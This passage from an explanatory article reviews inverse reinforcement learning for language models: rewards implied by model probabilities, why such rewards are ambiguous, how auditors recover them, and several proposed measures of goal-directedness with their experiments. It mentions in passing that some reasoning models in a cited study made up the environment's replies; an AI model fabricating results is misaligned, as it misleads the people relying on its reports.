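Comparing the first two bounds also doesn't show that likelihood training is worse, since a loose upper bound may be far above the actual loss. The assumed expert maximises reward plus entropy. On that measure, the likelihood-trained model falls short by λ times its KL divergence from the expert, which is at most λTε, so its bound also grows only linearly with length. The policy that always writes one answer has no entropy and can do much worse by this measure. The theorem mostly reflects its assumption about the expert, because if people write better texts more often, the most probable text is the best one.

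In practice, training did help. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as both the policy and the fixed source of the reward:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 |

The reward is very unlikely to have taught the model which final answers are correct, because the final answer comes at the end of the working, where tokens count for little. With a weight that falls by 5% per token, the 301st token counts about a five-millionth as much as the first. The improvement more likely comes from a tidier style. In the paper's example, the original model tries to solve a cubic equation by writing Python code and making up its output, while the trained model factorises the equation and gets the right answer.

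Weak or even meaningless rewards can produce gains like these in this model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points with random rewards. Comparing the gains here with those from random rewards, or from sampling the original model at a lower temperature, would show whether the logits contributed anything specific.

Li and colleagues point out that a second round of training on the new model's own reward would achieve nothing, because the model is already optimal for that reward. They also warn that the reward may favor false or harmful answers that fit the model's learned patterns. For example, a popular misconception can be more probable under the model than the correct answer.

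### Rewards measured against a reference model

When training penalises distance from a reference model instead of rewarding entropy, the same probabilities imply a different reward. The total reward of a text is then β log(π/π_ref), again up to a constant for each prompt. Here is the two-token model with β = 1 and two possible reference models, one of which gives all four texts the same probability:

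| Text | Model | Reward, equal reference | Second reference | Reward, second reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Ay | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Bx | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| By | 0.04 | −1.83 | 0.10 | −0.92 |

With the equal reference, Bx has the highest reward. With the second reference, Ay has the highest reward and Bx's is much lower. If training started from the second model, it cut the probability of Bx from 0.60 to 0.36, which suggests that the reward for Bx was relatively low. Bx is still the most common text only because it started out so common.

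An auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning rewarded therefore needs the model from before fine-tuning, which the developer has but outsiders often don't. A model that has only been pretrained has no obvious earlier model to compare with. The usual default is a uniform reference, which takes us back to plain log-probabilities.

The reward also doesn't determine the behaviour without the reference model, so a model could recognise Hamiltonian cycles without being able to write any. Razin and colleagues prove that an implied reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one even when training has multiplied the probability of a correct answer by at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, which is too small to matter if the reference model almost never finds a correct answer.

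### Many planners, many rewards

So far the reward has been ambiguous even though the model was soft-optimal by assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without such an assumption. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, and very different pairs can produce it:

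- The planner ignores the reward and always follows the observed policy. The reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the simplest pair is probably not a sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each of the three odd pairs consists of that program plus a few fixed lines, so it is almost as simple as any pair can be. They argue that a description that separates an agent's aims from its mistakes is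 probably longer, because it contains extra information.

The log-probability reward is closely related to the second pair, since its description is the language model plus a logarithm. A reversed pair also exists for language models. One can describe the two-token model as a planner that makes texts exponentially less probable the more reward they earn, with −log π as the reward. Under this description, By earns the highest reward, but the model writes it only 4% of the time.

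This limits the case for simple rewards as an inductive bias. Preferring a short reward is a meaningful constraint when the planner is fixed, as it was in Ziebart and colleagues' study of taxi drivers. If the planner can also vary, the shortest reward is zero, and the planner has to account for all the behaviour.

Replies to this argument add an assumption about how rational the agent is, most commonly soft-optimality. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They still needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the agent was close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong one, but the errors from approximating a planner with a neural network outweighed this benefit.

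It is easier to infer a reward from a language model's behavior than from a person's because developers know how they trained the model. If they used reinforcement learning with a known penalty and a known reference model, the planner is roughly known and only the reward is missing. The planner is not known exactly because real training stops well short of the optimum.

### Recovering a known reward

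Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested the recovery of rewards on models whose true reward they knew. They took two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and used reinforcement learning to make them write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They then set out to recover this reward as follows:

1. Pair non-toxic outputs of the trained model with toxic outputs of the model before reinforcement learning.
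2. Represent each output by the vector of numbers that the base model computes for it, and let the reward be a weighted sum of those numbers. Only the weights are adjustable.
3. Adjust the weights to widen the gap between the two rewards in each pair, with a heavier penalty if the toxic output scores higher.

This is a maximum-margin method, based on the same idea as Ng and Russell's heuristic of separating the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives.

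In a demonstration with 500 sentences of the form "The [entity] is [adjective]", the recovered reward identified non-toxic sentences with 0.75 precision and 0.90 recall. Its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40, but the true reward takes few distinct values, which limits how high the correlation can go. In the main experiment, Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered rewards on 500 sentences, half of them toxic. Accuracy was 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one.

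Both recovered rewards slightly outperformed the true reward at this task, which is odd, because a faithful copy would repeat the original's mistakes. The pairing in step 1 may explain this. Sorting outputs by toxicity adds information that doesn't come from the model's behaviour, so the recovered rewards are partly ordinary toxicity classifiers. An auditor couldn't sort the outputs this way without already knowing what the training had rewarded.

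Accuracy did depend on the model's behaviour, though. When the original reinforcement learning had gone badly, accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model was about 50%, no better than guessing. With the good recovered rewards, adding toxic words to a harmless sentence made its reward negative, and removing toxic words from a sentence raised its reward.

Joselowitz and colleagues observed the ambiguity of rewards in their results. They trained for 60 passes through the data and kept the reward from each pass. Eight of the 60 rewards classified sentences about equally well, but some gave toxic sentences large negative values while others gave non-toxic sentences large positive ones. They see this as a strength, because the different rewards might reflect different human preferences and a developer could choose among them.

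That interpretation is doubtful. All eight come from a single training run on the same data, so differences in human preferences can't explain the contrast between them. Part of the contrast also has no effect on behaviour. Subtracting 10 from every reward turns a reward for harmless text into a penalty for toxic text, but training on either would produce the same policy.

A recovered reward should also work for training. Joselowitz and colleagues trained the original models on the recovered rewards and measured how likely they were to produce toxic text on a standard set of prompts, over 15 runs:

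| Training | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| True reward | 6.7% ± 0.4 | 22.2% ± 1.2 |
| Good recovered reward | 6.2% ± 1.0 | 22.3% ± 0.6 |
| Poor recovered reward | 16.5% ± 3.2 | 23.6% ± 0.5 |

For the smaller model, the good recovered reward worked as well as the true one, and both roughly halved toxicity. The larger model is a weak test because even the true reward barely changed it. Both models are tiny by current standards, and toxicity is an easy target because a few words often reveal it. Rewards for honesty or helpfulness would be harder to express as a weighted sum of a small model's features.

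*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), by several of the same researchers, addresses the ambiguity with Bayesian IRL, which infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, so an auditor can see where the inference is uncertain. The distribution narrowed over successive rounds of evidence, and training with the refined reward reduced toxicity about as well as training with the true one. But evidence can narrow the distribution only where rewards predict different behaviour. If two rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt, or only in how they divide the total among tokens, every text has the same probability under both, and the choice between them depends entirely on the auditor's prior assumptions.

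## Testing whether a goal explains what a model does

Every policy is soft-optimal for some reward, so a reward that fits a language model's output is not by itself evidence that the model pursues a goal. A goal-directed explanation is informative when it could have failed to predict the behaviour and predicts it better than a description without goals. Several groups have developed measures based on this idea, and some have applied them to language models.

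### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, people use the laws of physics and their knowledge of how the system is built. In the intentional stance, they treat the system "as if it were a rational agent" and predict that it will act on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. On Dennett's view, people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict its behavior.

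*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating when it's too cold" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks strong moves even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

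Like AlphaGo, a language model is an enormous list of weights that reacts to its input, and AlphaGo shows that this doesn't rule out a goal. But winning at Go has a short definition, and nobody has found an equally short one for what a pretrained model's text achieves.

### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's criterion into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They take a utility function U, which plays the same role as a reward function, and ask how well the assumption that a policy serves U predicts its actions. For a Markov decision process with N actions to choose from at each step, the definition comes to

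MEG(π, U) = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/N)]

The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and the average is over episodes in which π chooses the actions. The prediction π_β is the soft-optimal policy for U. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably π_β picks good actions. The second term is the score of a uniform guess. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row, with cheese at the left or right end. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time:

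1. The soft-optimal policy goes towards the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)).
2. The best prediction matches the mouse's 80%, which requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
3. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. A uniform guess scores ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Because the method picks the best β, doubling every utility doesn't change the score. The best β can also be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could attach a minus sign in such cases.

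MEG measures how much evidence the behaviour provides for a goal, not how strongly the policy was optimised. In a small grid world, the researchers enlarged the goal area from one square to four and used an optimal policy each time. MEG for the true utility fell as the task got easier, because more policies would have done well by chance. The researchers also used a small neural network to search for the utility that best predicted each policy. MEG for that utility stayed high, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted the policies better than the true utility did. The best-fitting goal can therefore be narrower than the goal the policy was optimised for.

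### The same measure on four tokens

Suppose a review begins "The food was", and a model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the continuations "good", "great", "poor" and "awful". A uniform guess has an average log-probability of −ln 4 = −1.386. The table shows how much several utilities improve on that.

| Utility | Best prediction for the four tokens | Gain in nats | Share of the maximum |
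|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.106 | 100% |
| Prefer either of the first two | 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.082 | 77% |
| Avoid the last | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.072 | 68% |
| Prefer the first | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.054 | 51% |
| Prefer the first or third | 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.020 | 19% |
| Prefer the first or last | 0.25 each | 0 | 0% |

The goal "Prefer either of the first two" amounts to a preference for praise, and it captures most of what can be predicted. A goal of the same form can also fail, as the last two rows show.

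An unrestricted utility cannot fail. Setting U to the model's own log-probabilities and β to 1 makes the prediction perfect, and the score becomes

MEG = log N − entropy of the policy

This score depends only on how predictable the policy is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that repeats one word endlessly scores 10.8 nats per token, the maximum. A model whose choices have an entropy of 3 nats per token scores 7.8. Sampling from that model at a lower temperature would raise its score without changing its goals.

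MacDermott and colleagues accept that scoring a language model against the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. They instead let the utility depend only on chosen variables, such as where a mouse ends up rather than its individual moves. This is harder with text because the state contains every token the model has written. To be informative, the utility has to depend on some feature of the text, such as whether a review is positive or an answer is correct.

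Chance is also a poor baseline for text. Random tokens almost never form a sentence, so a policy that is random apart from a preference for praise would write gibberish with some compliments in it, and would predict real reviews very badly. A reference model would be a better baseline, although MacDermott and colleagues don't define a version that uses one. Suppose the reference model writes positive reviews half the time and a fine-tuned model does so 80% of the time. Shifting the reference model towards praise then improves the prediction by 0.19 nats per review, by the same arithmetic as for the mouse. If the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the reference model is 5 nats per review, a preference for praise explains about 4% of what fine-tuning changed.

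### Penalising complicated goals

Picking the best row of the table after seeing the probabilities biases the test in favor of goals. There are seven ways to split four tokens into a preferred and a dispreferred group. If all seven are equally likely beforehand, specifying which one applies takes ln 7 = 1.95 nats of information. At 0.082 nats per token, the total gain from the preference for praise exceeds this amount after 24 such choices. If every context needed its own split and occurred only once, the gain would never exceed the information needed to specify the splits.

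Orseau and colleagues built this kind of accounting into their measure, and they also gave goals a real competitor. They compare two descriptions of a system. An "agent" has a goal and mostly takes the best action for it. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the average probability of the behaviour under all descriptions of that type, weighted by their prior probabilities. In the general version, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so long descriptions count for little.

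They tested a simpler version on paths through a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal for the agents. The devices chose each move based on the previous move and the content of the square ahead. The table shows the negative logarithm of each M, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
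| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to a balloon makes the agent description about 940 times more probable. Even the very inefficient route counts as goal-directed, because that balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. The fourth row uses agents that may switch goals on the way. Without switching, the agent figure rises to 92.1 and the device description scores better. A uniform guess would score 138.6 on the random path, so neither description explains anything there.

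The device description makes this test stricter than MEG. In the four-token example, the device description "write one of the first two tokens 70% of the time" is as short as the goal "prefer the first two tokens" and makes the same predictions, so the goal adds nothing. A goal can be the better explanation only when it is short and replaces many separate reactions, which is also when a simple reward is a useful inductive bias.

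Comparing description lengths isn't enough to decide whether a system is better described as an agent or a device. A general-purpose planning program can turn any goal into a device, so the device description is never longer than the goal plus a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalises computing time. But this penalty doesn't count the time their agents spend planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising the length of goals more heavily. They call the result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's priors.

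*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a measure that Kosoy proposed in 2023, which is even closer to the argument for simple rewards. For each candidate goal, it takes the length of the shortest program that serves the goal at least as well as the observed policy does, then subtracts the combined length of the goal and a model of the world. The policy's score is the largest difference across goals. A high score means that the policy does something easy to state but hard to specify step by step. However, nobody can compute this score in practice. For texts of limited length, a short program could also try every possible text and pick the one that best serves the goal, so the difference could never exceed the length of that program. Any practical version for text would also have to count computing time.

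### Sparse rewards as simple rewards

Xu and Rivera replaced description length with sparsity. A reward is sparse if it is close to zero in all but a few states. Their measure compares two ways of generating policies, for instance optimising a random sparse reward and optimising a random reward that covers every state. A classifier learns to tell the two groups of policies apart. If it gives a new policy a probability p of belonging to the sparse-reward group, the policy's score is p/(1 − p), so p = 0.8 gives a score of 4.

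In random environments with ten states, simple classifiers could tell optimised policies from random ones, mainly because optimised policies stay in the same state less often. Using the same features, they couldn't tell sparse from dense rewards. In a taxi-driving game, a graph neural network could, but it failed another check. Its scores barely changed when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of each policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

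To test language models, they fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on school mathematics. They computed the likelihood loss on every token for the "dense" version, and on only one or ten tokens per sequence for the "sparse" versions. They then trained a classifier on the models' internal activations. It ranked models fine-tuned on a second mathematics dataset in the expected order, with the one-token models as the most sparse.

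This shows that the amount of training signal has a detectable effect on a network, but it provides little evidence about goals, because both versions used likelihood training. If the tokens are chosen at random, as Xu and Rivera state, the sparse loss has the same average gradient as the dense one and differs only in noise. Their description of the code mentions the last tokens instead, in which case the sparse models were trained only on the ends of answers.

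For text, sparsity is also an unreliable measure of simplicity. A dense reward can have a short description, such as "one point for each vowel". A reward on an arbitrary 1% of all prefixes is sparse, but listing those prefixes would take more space than any computer has.

### Whose goal, and how specific?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of its examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Wandering at random is then as good a strategy as any, so maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Any method that infers goals from behaviour has this limit, because actions reveal no preference when they all lead to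 the same result.

Granularity is a more serious problem, because adding a condition to a goal often changes no prediction in the situations observed. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, or it may want to end its hunger or keep the cheese from others. A model that writes favourable reviews could be serving "be positive", "please the shop" or "sound like a satisfied customer". To tell these goals apart, a researcher needs prompts on which they predict different text, such as a request to review a dangerous toy. Even then, other goals will always predict the same text as the goal that fits.

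Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that react to each other. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. A chatbot is in a similar position, because the user's next message depends on its answer. Most of the IRL experiments on text avoid this by treating a single answer as the whole episode.

They also object to looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to infer the task from the raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many different ways a network can implement the same goal. This result doesn't directly apply to Xu and Rivera's classifiers, which read activations rather than weights.

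They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues nearly agree, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides. But a fit can still be informative, because a goal chosen in advance can predict new behaviour badly. For example, when the names for the moves changed, Lin and colleagues' fine-tuned Sokoban model kept using the old ones. The goal "solve the puzzle, using the old names" predicts this behaviour, while "follow the prompt" doesn't.

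### Purposeful authors and their imitators

Likelihood training may produce goal-directed structure without any inferred reward, because the people who wrote the training text had goals. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model predicting the next word sometimes infers an approximate representation of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions. On this account, the representation then influences what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence what the person writes.

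Andreas illustrates the claim with an invented encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of statements A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no information about who wrote them. Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believes both sets, which is close to the original proportions. A linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth statement. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

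Real models provide similar evidence. Andreas describes a 2017 study in which a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. The neuron's value predicted a simplified star rating with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt. This rose to 58% with a prompt that introduced a careful "Professor Smith" and fell below 20% with one full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no answers to the test questions, so they seem to have changed which kind of author the model imitated.

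One reply is that representing many authors' goals is different from having a goal of one's own. Andreas likewise writes that the encyclopedia model as a whole is "clearly not" an agent with communicative intent, because its beliefs change from one article to the next.

MEG can represent both sides of this disagreement. Suppose a model trained on reviews writes favourable ones half the time. Its score for the goal "write a favourable review" is zero. After a favourable first sentence, however, it may continue favourably 95% of the time, which scores 0.49 out of a maximum of 0.69. After an unfavourable one, it scores equally well for the opposite goal. The utility "agree with your opening" predicts both cases, so the model looks goal-directed if the utility may depend on the context. MacDermott and colleagues allow this because an agent that follows instructions has different aims under different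 instructions. But the more the utility may vary with the context, the closer it gets to an unrestricted one. The goal "continue as this author would" covers everything a good predictor does, and describing that goal in full means describing every author.

Whether likelihood training produces less goal-directed models than reinforcement learning is an open question. A commenter on *Decision Transformer Tool AIs Are Secret Agent AIs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, expects a difference of degree but offers no experiment. The commenter argues that a likelihood-trained model has to simulate goal-directed people to predict well, but its training mostly pushes it to cover every possibility. Reinforcing a model's own best samples lets it give up variety for quality. Xu and Rivera, also without an experiment, go further and speculate that the very dense signal in pretraining could produce a capable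 model that isn't goal-directed at all.

### Do language models use what they can do?

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it, or because it doesn't apply the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these causes. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

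To estimate the last quantity, they test each ability separately and simulate how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task. If random choices give a 15 cm tower, the simulated height is 17 cm, and the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 0.75.

The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. In another, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task required it to build those towers as well, while the environment occasionally changed its actions or interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all these demands.

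The researchers tested eight now-dated models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per setting. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on some task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though both appeared to fall somewhat short when they had to measure the blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but instead built a poor pair of towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little.

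The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests a stable property, though it is unclear which one. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short. A model that saves effort for this reason serves a different goal rather than none, but their measure covers only the goal stated in the prompt. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

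### Looking for beliefs and plans inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text, one step at a time, with the whole maze visible. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open to densely walled.

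The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest mazes and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The goal "reach the marked square" therefore predicts most of the model's moves, even under changes that would disrupt a list of memorised reactions.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. The goal in the prompt doesn't predict these detours on its own.

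Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its internal representation of the maze. They trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations before it began to reason. This decoder identified the squares with about 70% accuracy and usually placed the player and the goal close to their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% on average were optimal in the reconstructed one. They conclude that many errors came from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

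The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some wrong moves would be optimal in any inaccurate map by chance. The paper doesn't report how many. Overall, the real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstruction did (an average of 86.9% against 82.5% across maze sizes).

A second decoder predicted the next ten moves from the activations. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Using the activations from before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activations contain some information about a plan, mostly about its first step. It is less clear whether the model uses the information these decoders find. Replacing activations with those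 from a different maze changed the model's moves only when the researchers did it in all layers at once.

### Comparing the two kinds of training

None of these studies compares an IRL-trained language model with a likelihood-trained one. Everitt et al. and Arghal et al. tested finished commercial or open models on goals stated in the prompt, and those models had been trained with a combination of methods. The IRL experiments, from the early text GANs to RARO and PARED, measured task scores, diversity and win rates. We therefore do not know whether inferring a reward makes a model's behaviour easier to explain by a goal.

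With existing methods, one could make this comparison by training two copies of the same model on the same demonstrations, one by SFT and one by IRL, and letting both reason before they answer. The goal would have to be fixed in advance and stated independently of the learned reward, because an IRL policy will score well on the reward it was trained to maximise. One would then estimate β on some prompts and test the prediction on others, including prompts where the goal and the demonstrators' habits would lead to different answers.

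The two models would also need similar entropy. Adversarial training made the early text GANs much less random, and any drop in randomness raises MEG for an unrestricted utility. If the models' entropy differed, IRL could appear to produce more goal-directed models when it had only produced more repetitive ones.
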